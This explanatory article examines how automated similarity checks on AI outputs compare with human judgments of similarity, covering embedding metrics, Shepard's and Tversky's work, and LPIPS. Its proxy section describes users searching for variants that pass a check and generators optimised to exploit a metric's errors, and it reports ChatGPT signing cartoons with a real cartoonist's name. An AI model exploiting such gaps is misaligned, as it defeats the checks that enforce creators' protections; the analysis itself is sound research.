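# Machine similarity metrics and human judgments of similarity: what the gaps mean for automated checks on AI outputs

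## What is a similarity check, and why does it matter whether it agrees with people?

A similarity check is an automated test that compares an AI system's output with another item, computes a number for how alike the two are, and passes or blocks the output depending on which side of a fixed threshold the number falls. Such checks exist because many rules for AI systems require or forbid likeness. For example, a translation has to keep the meaning of its source, and a synthetic voice must not sound like a particular actor. People are the authority on whether two things are alike in the sense these rules intend, but they cannot review millions of outputs a day, so the number stands in for their judgment. The check enforces a rule only to the extent that its results match the judgments people would make.

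Suppose a company promises that its image generator will not imitate a certain illustrator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a similar rule, a refusal that triggers when a user asks for an image in the style of a living artist. This safeguard checks the request, but a picture can imitate an artist whom the request never named. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) recounts such a case from an investigation by Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism. A fan of Dolly Parton had asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon", and the result carried the pen name of the cartoonist Brendan Loper. Strangers wrote to Loper to ask whether he had drawn it. After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning on such requests but still signed some generic cartoons with real cartoonists' names.

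So the company also wants to test the picture itself.

### From two pictures to one number

A similarity metric is a program that takes two items and returns a number for how alike they are. (Many are not metrics in the mathematical sense, which requires, among other things, that the distance from A to C never exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.) The reference is the item that the other one is compared against, here the illustrator's work.

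Many current metrics start from an embedding, a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an item, so that geometry can do the comparing. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

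Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the illustrator's work is at (3, 4) and a new picture is at (4, 3). The products of their matching numbers add up to 24, and each list has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For another picture at (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25, or 0.6. A check that blocks everything above a threshold (the fixed line) of 0.8 would stop the first new picture and let the second reach the user.

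*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a similarity check for artistic style. The researchers trained a network to produce embeddings of style, then averaged the embeddings of each artist's paintings into one "prototype" for each of 96 artists. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-source image generator, make paintings in each artist's style, and scored every result against the prototype with a dot product, which equals the cosine when both vectors have length 1. Images in the style of Georges Seurat scored high. Images in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a popular name in prompts, scored low, and they did look little like his work. After finishing the study, the researchers came across a report that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had left Rutkowski's art out of the training data, which is decent evidence that the score reflects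 real differences in style.

Much less evidence supports the cut-offs. After looking through the generated pictures, Somepalli and colleagues hypothesised that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. They did not ask the artists, or a panel of viewers, where to set the cut-offs.

Averaging can also let exact copies through. In the two-number example, an illustrator who works half in ink, at (1, 0), and half in watercolour, at (0, 1), has a prototype at (0.5, 0.5). An exact copy of one of the ink drawings scores 0.71 against that prototype, which is below the 0.8 line, so the copy passes.

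### Two kinds of rule and two kinds of error

The illustrator's rule is a stay-away rule, which means an output must not be similar to the reference. Rules for translation, summarising or photo restoration are stay-close rules, which require an output to remain similar to the reference. Either kind of check can fail in two ways. A false pass lets through an output that people would say breaks the rule, and a false block stops an output that people would say keeps it. If an error is large enough to push the score across the threshold, the kind of rule determines which failure results.

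| Error in the score | Under a stay-away rule | Under a stay-close rule |
|---|---|---|
| Too high (the items look less alike to people than the score implies) | False block | False pass |
| Too low (the items look more alike to people than the score implies) | False pass | False block |

Whether a metric is cautious or lax therefore depends on the rule it is used to enforce. For example, a score that measures only colour and texture would, as a stay-away check, block harmless pictures that happen to share the illustrator's palette. As a stay-close check on restored photographs, it would let through a changed face as long as the skin tones stayed the same.

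Moving the threshold or adding another filter usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. OpenAI measured both kinds on its 2025 image generator, whose safeguards were not similarity checks but involve the same tradeoff. In test conversations that outside testers wrote to break the rules, the system with filters on prompts and outputs avoided violating policy in 95.5 percent of cases and avoided wrongly refusing in 94.1 percent. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first figure rose to 97.1 percent and the second fell to 85.6 percent. Whether that change is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is, which no metric can determine.

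### Ranking and thresholding

Most benchmarks for similarity metrics test ranking, with questions such as "Which of these two pictures is closer to the illustrator's work?", because people find these easy to answer and researchers find the answers easy to score. Most checks need thresholding, which means answering questions such as "Is this picture close enough to count as imitation?", because a generator usually produces one picture at a time and each one needs a decision.

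A metric can rank images well even if its threshold is in the wrong place. Somepalli and colleagues tested their embeddings by taking a painting and searching a database of about 64,000 for others by the same artist. The top match was right 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.09 percent for random guessing, and many of the errors were ones an art student might make, such as mistaking Monet for Sisley or Picasso for Braque. These results show strong ranking, but they have no bearing on whether 0.8 is the right threshold. Halving every score would leave each ranking unchanged but move every picture above 0.8 below it.

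The scale of a similarity score is arbitrary. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *The Art That Poses Back*, asked twelve living artists for three works each and had ChatGPT make two pastiches (new works in the manner of the original) of each one. They then compared originals and pastiches using five different embeddings. Expressed as cosine similarities, the averages for the same pairs of pictures were 0.94 with an embedding that registers colour and texture, 0.80 with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, about 0.54 with two others, and 0.33 with VGG19, an older image-recognition network. A check that blocks scores above 0.8 would therefore block the average pastiche with the first embedding and pass it with the last three, while the CLIP average falls at the threshold. The embeddings also ranked the pairs somewhat differently, with correlations between them from 0.54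 to 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026) applies the same five embeddings to pastiches made by Google's Gemini, so a company would still have to choose between them.

The artists gave the pastiches an average of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how far they recognised their own visual language. Dinu and colleagues convert this into a distance of 0.642 and note that it is close to the VGG19 distance of 0.648 for the first set of pastiches. This doesn't show that the metric agrees with the artists, because the two averages can coincide even if the scores differ for every picture. The artists' scale also starts at 1, so a proper rescaling gives 0.713. The researchers attribute the low scores partly to a failure to reproduce composition, but their prompt had told ChatGPT to use a different composition.

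A metric can also rank pictures well for each reference and still fail with a single threshold, if its scores run higher for some references than for others. If every picture compared with a pen-and-ink artist got an extra 0.2, the order within that artist's pictures would stay the same, but a threshold that works for painters would block far too many ink pictures. *StyleJudge* (2026) offers a hint of this. It presents a small model that rates how well a picture has taken on the style of an example, and compares the model's ratings with people's. Subtracting each style's average from both sets of ratings raised the correlation between them, though only to a modest 0.368 on 728 pairs. Some of the disagreement was therefore in the average rating of each style, and that kind of disagreement makes a single threshold unreliable.

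### The score as a proxy

The company's promise was about imitation as people see it, but the check only tests whether a cosine is below 0.8. The score is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for one that is not, and the generator is held only to the proxy. This makes similarity checks a small and unusually measurable case of a general problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People describe what they intend in human terms, but the enforcement uses numbers, so any part of the intention that the numbers don't capture goes unenforced.

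Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses the relation between a measure and its goal as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. For a similarity check, M is the score, G is how alike people find the two items, and ξ is the metric's error.

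G is less simple than it looks in the formula, because somebody has to decide whose judgment counts. In Loper's case, it was that of ordinary readers, who took the cartoon for a real one. Dinu and colleagues asked the artists. Somepalli and colleagues defined style by the artist's name on the painting, a choice they defend as workable but do not present as the truth about style. They also asked 30 untrained people to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given picture, and the people did worse than most of the networks. So a metric can be better than laypeople at attributing paintings and still be the wrong measure for a rule about what laypeople would take for an imitation.

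Replacing the similarity score with a more capable judge changes the size of ξ, the gap between the check and human judgment, but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that reasons about content policies and inspects each finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI evaluated these automated safeguards with labels that were also automated, and it cautions that the labels may contain errors.

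### Ordinary, searched-for and optimised outputs

The size of the error depends on where the outputs come from. Three conditions need separate treatment because evidence from one is poor evidence about the others.

Under ordinary conditions, the generator answers everyday requests and the score does not influence which outputs it produces. The score's error is then its error on typical outputs. Most published figures for agreement between metrics and people were measured under these or similar conditions.

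In a deliberate search, a person or program tries many variants to find one on which the score and human judgment disagree. Suppose a check wrongly passes one imitation in a thousand. A user who can make a thousand independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. A user who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts, even though the check is no worse, because they no longer pick variants at random.

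Optimising a generator for the score can exploit the metric's errors even when nobody is looking for a flaw. Training the generator this way, or keeping the best-scoring of many drafts, rewards high M, and M can be high because G is high or because ξ is. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an output that scores four points above average gets, on average, two of those points from real likeness and two from error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) similarly models optimisation by keeping only the cases that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so results about unbounded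 scores apply only loosely, but selecting for high scores still risks selecting for error. Under a stay-away rule, low scores are rewarded instead, which pushes the generator towards pictures that score low but may still look like the illustrator's.

Theoretical work makes similar distinctions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that typical outputs avoid the failures that appear when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that has a separate category for adversaries who game the proxy. The boundary between search and optimisation may not hold for very capable generators, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models selected for a high score from a learned proxy,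 set aside cases where the model actively manipulates the proxy because it judged the models it used, from 2022 or earlier, not powerful enough to do so.

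## How do people judge similarity, and how is that measured?

To measure a metric's error, researchers first have to measure people's judgments of similarity. They can't observe a person's sense of similarity directly, so they infer it from answers to questions. The answers depend partly on the form of the question, and five forms are common.

| Format | What a person does | What the answers yield |
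|---|---|---|
| Numerical rating | Gives a pair a number, for example from 0 to 10 | A similarity value for each pair |
| Two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) | Says which of two items is more like a reference | An order of candidates around that reference |
| Odd-one-out task | Picks the least similar of three items | The closest pair among the three |
| Just-noticeable difference | Says whether two items are the same or different, while the experimenter varies how far apart they are | The smallest difference that people notice on a set share of trials, often 75 percent |
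| Identification | Names a single item, often after a very brief look | How often people mistake each item for each of the others |

Ratings come closest to what is needed to set a threshold, because each one puts a value on a single pair. But covering every pair takes many ratings, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, and 120 pictures make 7,140 pairs. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 7 means the same as another's 5. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, dealt with this in one of their datasets by rescaling each person's answers before averaging them.

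Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, used comparisons instead of scores because people find it hard to score pairs of images consistently. But comparisons yield only an order, so they can't show where a threshold should go.

A just-noticeable difference sets a cut-off at the point where people start to tell two items apart. That suits a rule such as "compression must not visibly change the picture", but it is little help with a rule about style or meaning, because nearly every pair such a rule covers is visibly different.

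### Shepard's law

Embeddings represent items as points in a space and treat closeness as likeness. Psychologists had the same idea decades earlier. Roger Shepard, in work published between 1957 and 1987, proposed that items have positions in a "psychological space" and that similarity falls roughly exponentially with the distance d between them:

s = e^(−d)

Similarity is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. The first step away from an item therefore lowers similarity by 0.63, and the third lowers it by only 0.09. A metric whose distances were exactly proportional to psychological distance would rank items as people do, but equal steps on its scale would not correspond to equal changes in judged similarity.

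Shepard developed a method called multidimensional scaling to find the positions. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of items. A program then moves points in a space with a few dimensions until more similar pairs are closer together. The version Shepard used relies only on the order of the similarities, so the shape of the curve that links similarity to distance can be found from the data instead of being assumed in advance.

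Shepard's 1987 argument for an exponential curve starts from a practical problem. Suppose a bird eats a berry, falls ill, and must decide whether to avoid a slightly redder one. The harmful berries fill some region of the space, but the bird doesn't know how wide the region is. If the region has width L and is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry, the chance that it also includes a berry at distance d is 1 − d/L, or zero when d is greater than L. Averaging over the possible widths gives a curve that falls fast and then flattens, because only the wide regions can include distant berries. With one particular spread of widths, the average is exactly exponential.

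The early evidence for the law came from small sets of simple items, such as colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals. Marjieh and colleagues tested it on 605,019 judgments about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. An exponential curve accounted for 85 percent of the variation in similarity for animals, 58 percent for fruits and 65 percent for vegetables, compared with 78, 44 and 51 percent for a straight line. A quadratic curve fit almost as well as the exponential, so the data are stronger evidence that similarity drops steeply with distance and then levels off than that it follows an exponential exactly. The distances were also estimated from the same judgments that the curve had to fit, so the study tests the curve's shape but not whether a psychological space exists.

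In many identification experiments, confusion follows a bell curve, e^(−d²), rather than Shepard's exponential. The bell curve stays high for small distances before it drops. Chater and Vitányi (2003) suggest in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that the bell curve appears when people struggle to see the difference between items, and that the exponential holds when they can see it easily. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that Shepard's derivation also covers only the step from one known item to one new one. This limit matters for checks on style, because viewers know an illustrator's style from many drawings.

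### From mistakes to a similarity value

Identification experiments need a further step, because a raw count of mistakes mixes likeness with habit. Someone who answers "E" whenever in doubt will call many letters E, whether or not they look like one. The similarity-choice model, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1963, separates the two. The probability that a person answers j when shown i is

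P(j|i) = b_j s_ij / Σ_k b_k s_ik

Here s_ij is the similarity of i and j, which is the same in both directions and equals 1 when i and j are the same item. The bias b_j is the person's general tendency to answer j. The denominator sums over all the permitted answers, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Dividing the probability of a mistake by the probability of the right answer removes the sum, and multiplying the results for the two directions removes the biases. What remains is

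s_ij = √[ P(j|i) P(i|j) / ( P(i|i) P(j|j) ) ]

Suppose people name each of two letters correctly 80 percent of the time, mistake it for the other letter 10 percent of the time, and give a different wrong answer the rest of the time. Then s = √(0.1 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.8)) = 0.125. Under Shepard's law, the distance between the letters is −ln 0.125, or 2.08.

Now suppose the letters are E and F, and people lean towards answering "E". When shown F, they answer "E" 16 percent of the time and "F" 64 percent of the time. When shown E, they answer "F" only 5 percent of the time and "E" 80 percent of the time. The formula still gives 0.125, even though the mistakes are now lopsided.

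### Tversky's objections

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the idea of similarity as distance. A distance must be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality. Tversky argued that human judgments of similarity violate the first requirement and cast doubt on the second.

The direction of a comparison affected both which phrasing people preferred and how similar they rated the items. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. On average, ratings were higher when people judged how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one than when they judged the reverse.

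Habits of speech, or the biases that Luce's model removes, might explain this, so Tversky and a colleague ran a task in which nobody named anything. They flashed two block letters on a noisy screen, one after the other, and 32 people pressed a key for "same" or "different". One letter in each pair was a standard that people knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 percent of the time when the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is in E, compared with 12.4 percent when the standard was contained in the other letter.

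Tversky's alternative treats an item as a set of features instead of a point. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A−B) − β f(B−A)

A and B are the sets of features of items a and b. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those only a has, and B−A those only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky assumed that people focus on the item they are asked about, so α is larger than β.

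The letters E and F show how this produces asymmetry. If each straight line counts as one feature, F has three features and E has the same three plus one more. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 − 0 = 2.2. Cosine similarity gives the same number in both directions, so no threshold on it can reproduce this difference. The difference probably matters little in practice, since Tversky regarded symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings. It is still a reason for researchers to always ask people how similar the output is to the reference, rather than sometimes asking how similar the reference is to the output.

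Tversky's case against the triangle inequality is an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Embeddings have trouble reproducing this pattern. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.94, and so do Cuba and Russia, the angle within each pair is about 20 degrees. The angle between Jamaica and Russia is then at most about 40 degrees, so their cosine is at least about 0.77. As Tversky acknowledged, the example does not refute the inequality, because adding a large enough constant to every distance makes any set of judgments satisfy it. But it does suggest that people switch from one kind of likeness to another between comparisons.

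Tversky also found that people's similarity judgments depend on which other options they see. He asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that Norway and Sweden form a group, which makes the features that Austria shares with Hungary stand out.

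However, vote-splitting could explain much of this swing. If everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, and everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, then Hungary's share would have risen only from 51 to 60 percent, a small change for two groups of 35 people. Another of Tversky's experiments avoids this problem by using ratings. People rated the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries, and their average ratings were higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. In the mixed list, being European distinguished some pairs from others.

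The wording of the question also affects people's judgments. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67 percent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70 percent also chose the Germanys. The two German states had many well-known similarities and differences, and people seem to give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. People choose the more similar item in a 2AFC trial and the most different one in an odd-one-out trial, so the two formats may favor different metrics even with the same pictures.

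The contrast model also has a weakness, because someone has to list the features. Tversky had 40 people list the characteristics of 12 vehicles, and the lists predicted other people's similarity ratings with a correlation of 0.87. But *On the similarity of features* argues that people already rely on similarity judgments to identify features. For example, someone who says that two drawings share a "loose line" has already judged their lines to be similar.

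### Attention and the missing "in what respect"

Defenders of psychological space had a reply. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed that distances fit human judgments very well if each dimension has a weight that changes with the task. With two dimensions, the distance becomes

d = √( w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² )

where a larger w means that people pay more attention to that dimension. In a follow-up, Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, worked out the positions of 16 items from people's identification mistakes. With those positions and adjustable attention, his model accurately predicted how people sorted the same items in four different categorisation tasks.

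An example from *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) shows how the weight on each dimension affects similarity judgments. The task is to pick the odd one out among a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. If the first dimension is "contains an animal" and the second is "contains a vehicle", the dog is at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse and cart at (1, 1). With both weights at 0.5, the horse and cart is 0.71 from each of the others, so there is no clear answer. When people also see a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe. Raising the animal weight to 0.9 and lowering the vehicle weight to 0.1 also makes the canoe the odd one out, because the horse and cart is then 0.32 from the dog and 0.95 from the canoe.

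Born and colleagues built this kind of reweighting into image embeddings, using the context picture to set the weights. In one network that earlier researchers had already adjusted to match human judgments, the share of odd-one-out choices predicted correctly rose from 59.8 to 68.7 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a model without the context picture lacked information that people had used. In the original experiment, people picked the two images most like that central picture, and the researchers later turned those picks into odd-one-out questions.

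Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means little unless you say in what respect, because any two things have something in common. The psychologists Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner agreed in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared. But they argued that comparing things helps determine those respects, so people's judgments are less arbitrary than Goodman thought.

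Marjieh and colleagues' data show how much similarity judgments can depend on the respect in which things are compared. They asked people how similar two animals, fruits or vegetables looked, and how likely the second was to have a made-up enzyme if the first had it. Across pairs, the correlation between the two answers was 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Some of the drop is noise, since people's answers about vegetable enzymes were very inconsistent, but people clearly distinguish looking alike from sharing hidden properties.

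For a similarity check, the rule "the output must stay similar to the original" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the similarity is in wording, meaning, tone or layout. Otherwise, the metric's designers have in effect decided which kind of similarity counts, perhaps without noticing.

### Similarity is not confusion

Judging two things similar is different from mistaking one for the other, and a measure of one response can be a bad measure of the other. Identical twins look alike in photographs, and people mistake one twin for the other. A cup and a pencil drawing of it also look alike, but people don't mistake the drawing for the cup.

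Confusion depends on circumstances that have little to do with likeness, such as the viewing conditions and the set of answers people have in mind. When letters appear on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, people confuse ones they would never confuse on a page. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, tested how adding look-alikes of an item to the set affects judgments about that item. The psychologist Carol Krumhansl had proposed that crowding makes people draw finer distinctions, so that items in a crowded region seem less alike.

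Corter found no such effect on ratings. In one experiment, 51 students rated pairs of ellipses, and adding three near-copies of one ellipse did not reliably change how similar it seemed to the others. Nor did crowding reliably change how often people mistook two different letters for the same one. Crowding did change how people named letters, though the overall effect was only narrowly significant. Shown a C, people answered "E" 40 percent of the time when the set also contained H, O, Q and U, but 29 percent of the time when F and P replaced Q and U. Corter's plausible explanation is that naming involves choosing among answers, and F and P took some of the answers that would otherwise have gone to E.

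The similarity-choice formula removes most of this effect. Applied to Corter's figures, it gives C and E a similarity of 0.29 with the first set and 0.31 with the second. So we can use identification mistakes to measure similarity if we correct for the available answers, but someone who wants to prevent mistakes needs the raw rate.

Some rules are about confusion, such as bans on imitating an actor's voice to deceive callers, forging signatures or counterfeiting logos. Trademark law has its own tests of confusion. Brendan Loper's case also involves confusion, because strangers asked whether he had drawn the cartoon. Other rules are about similarity. A summary has to keep the meaning of a long report, though no reader would mistake one for the other. An illustrator may object to a generator that borrows their style even if every picture is labeled as machine-made.

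Using the wrong measure produces predictable errors. A counterfeit check based on a similarity threshold would falsely block an obvious parody of a logo, which is very similar to the original but fools nobody. A similarity check could also falsely pass a cloned voice that sounds slightly off beside a studio recording but may still convince a relative on a bad phone line.

### When people disagree

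All of these methods average the answers of people who disagree. Some of the disagreement is noise, and the amount varies with the material. When Marjieh and colleagues randomly split each pair's similarity ratings into two halves, the average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.89 for animals but 0.59 for fruits. Some of the disagreement is real, because people compare things in different respects. Wang and colleagues give the example of a cow statue and four other pictures. It is hard to say which picture is most like the statue overall, but easy to say which is most like it in colour, pose or background.

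Researchers often summarise agreement as human consensus, the probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer. Suppose five people do an odd-one-out trial and their votes split 3, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the consensus is the sum of their squares:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, because it can give the most popular answer every time, while a random person sometimes holds a minority view and then agrees with few others. A model that picks the majority answer agrees with a random voter 0.60 of the time. The highest score a model can get is therefore the average of the largest vote share, which is how Born and colleagues estimate it, and this is never lower than the human consensus. A metric that matches the consensus may still have a good deal of room to improve.

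Having few voters distorts both figures. The calculation above can draw the same person's vote twice, which always counts as agreement. In the example, only three of the ten pairs of different people agree, which gives a consensus of 0.30. Wang and colleagues report an average consensus of 67.5 percent on their odd-one-out questions, calculated from about five votes per question with repeated draws allowed. Counting only pairs of different people would lower it to roughly 59 percent.

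The ceiling has a similar bias. If people chose at random among three items, no model could agree with them more than a third of the time in the long run. Yet the largest share among five random votes averages 0.56, because some item always gets more than a third of the votes by chance. An accurate estimate of the ceiling needs more votes per question, or one set of voters to identify the majority answer and another to test it.

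Even a model at the true ceiling only reproduces the majority view, which may be the wrong target for a rule. Suppose one in five listeners mistakes a cloned voice for the real actor. Most listeners think it is someone else, so a check that matched the majority perfectly would let the recording through, and it would fool about 200,000 people in an audience of a million.

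## How do image metrics work, and how often do they agree with people?

The simplest image metrics compare two pictures pixel by pixel. In a greyscale picture, each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The mean squared error between pictures x and y, each with n pixels, is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Mean squared error (MSE) is the sum of the squared differences between two images' pixel values, divided by the number of values. L2 distance is the square root of the undivided sum, and PSNR, a common measure of image quality, is calculated from the logarithm of the MSE. For images of the same size, all three rank candidates in the same order.

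The formula treats each pixel separately, so it misses patterns. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of blurring, which makes a picture look very different to people but produces only a small L2 distance.

Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two colleagues published SSIM, the structural similarity index, in 2004 to try to fix this. SSIM moves a small window across both pictures and compares them within it using the average brightness μ, the variance σ² (how much the brightness varies) and the covariance σ_xy (whether the two pictures get lighter and darker in the same places).

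SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

A four-pixel example shows what SSIM fixes and what it doesn't. Suppose a patch of striped cloth has the brightness values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. Without SSIM's small constants, the scores for three changes to the patch are as follows.

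| Change | New values | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the patch | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Replace the stripes with flat grey | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Move the stripes by one pixel | 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.16 | −1 |

The MSE is the same whether the stripes get brighter or disappear. SSIM scores the two cases differently, as a person would. But both metrics give their worst score to stripes that have moved by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice on a real shirt. A stay-close check based on either metric could therefore block a harmless shift, and a stay-away check could pass a copy nudged sideways. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for cases where geometric distortion plays a large part.

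### LPIPS: comparing what a network computes

By the mid-2010s, researchers had noticed that networks trained to recognise objects were also useful for comparing pictures. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a metric called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It works in four steps:

1. Run both pictures through a recognition network, such as AlexNet from 2012, and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes at each position in the picture.
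2. Treat the activations at each position as a list, and scale the list to length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_hw − ŷ^l_0hw) ‖²

Here l is the layer, H_l and W_l are its height and width in positions, ŷ^l_hw is the scaled list for picture x at position (h, w), ŷ^l_0hw is the same for picture x₀, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If every weight is 1, the squared difference at each position equals 2 − 2cos, so LPIPS amounts to computing cosine similarity at every position of every layer. LPIPS is a distance, so a low score means the pictures are alike.

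Zhang and colleagues left the recognition network unchanged and adjusted only the weights (1,472 for the network VGG), fitting them to people's choices of which of two pictures was closer to a reference.

### Why LPIPS has two very different scores

The human choices came from BAPPS, a dataset of about 484,000 judgments that Zhang and colleagues built. In each 2AFC trial, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted versions, and picked the version closer to the original. Some distortions were blur, noise, compression or warping, and others came from real programs that sharpen, colour or interpolate images. The researchers used small patches so that people would focus on low-level detail rather than judge similarity in different respects.

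A metric's score on each question is the share of people who agree with its choice. If four people out of five pick the same patch as the metric, it scores 80 percent on that question. Guessing scores 50 percent on average. L2 scored 63.2 percent and SSIM 63.1 percent, so SSIM's more elaborate formula brought no advantage on these distortions. AlexNet's activations scored 68.9 percent with every weight set to 1. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports 69.8 percent for LPIPS with AlexNet and learned weights. Most of the improvement over L2 therefore comes from the recognition network, and the weights learned from human data added only about one percentage point.

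When Zhang and colleagues let human judgments change the whole network instead of just the weights, agreement with people rose on the kinds of distortion used in training. On the outputs of real programs, however, agreement was lower than when only the weights were adjusted. A similarity check has to work on the outputs of real generators, so judging a metric by data that resemble its training set can be misleading.

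No metric could score 100 percent on this test, because people often disagreed, so 69.8 percent is better than it sounds. People agreed with each other 73.9 percent of the time, though a metric that always sides with the majority can score higher. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) simulated metrics with varying amounts of error on the BAPPS votes and found that the best possible score was about 80 percent.

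Ghildyal and Liu kept only the questions on which all five people had picked the same patch, which left 12,227 of 36,344. L2 matched their choice on 79.7 percent of these, SSIM on 80.8 percent and LPIPS with AlexNet on 92.4 percent.

LPIPS scores 92.4 percent on questions with a clear answer, so it gets about one in 13 of them wrong. L2 is only 6.6 points behind LPIPS on the full dataset, but that score obscures a larger difference on the clear questions, where L2 makes more than two and a half times as many errors as LPIPS.

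Most of the questions behind the 69.8 percent figure had no clear answer. Together, the two figures imply that LPIPS scored roughly 58 percent on the contested questions, not far above guessing. Siding with the majority would have scored 60 percent on each three-to-two split and 80 percent on each four-to-one split. A company that quotes only the higher figure for its check leaves out the cases its users are most likely to dispute. Unanimity among five people is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because five people will all agree one time in 16 even on a question that divides the public evenly.

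### DreamSim: comparing whole pictures

LPIPS was built to compare a picture with a damaged copy of it. It works position by position, so it is less suited to two different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two dogs in slightly different poses. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this middle level of similarity, which includes pose, layout, and the number and shape of objects.

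To get suitable human judgments, the researchers first had the image generator Stable Diffusion make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People then said which of two pictures was more like the third. Over ten rounds of voting, the researchers dropped every set on which anyone disagreed. The remaining 20,019 sets, with about seven matching votes each, form the NIGHTS dataset.

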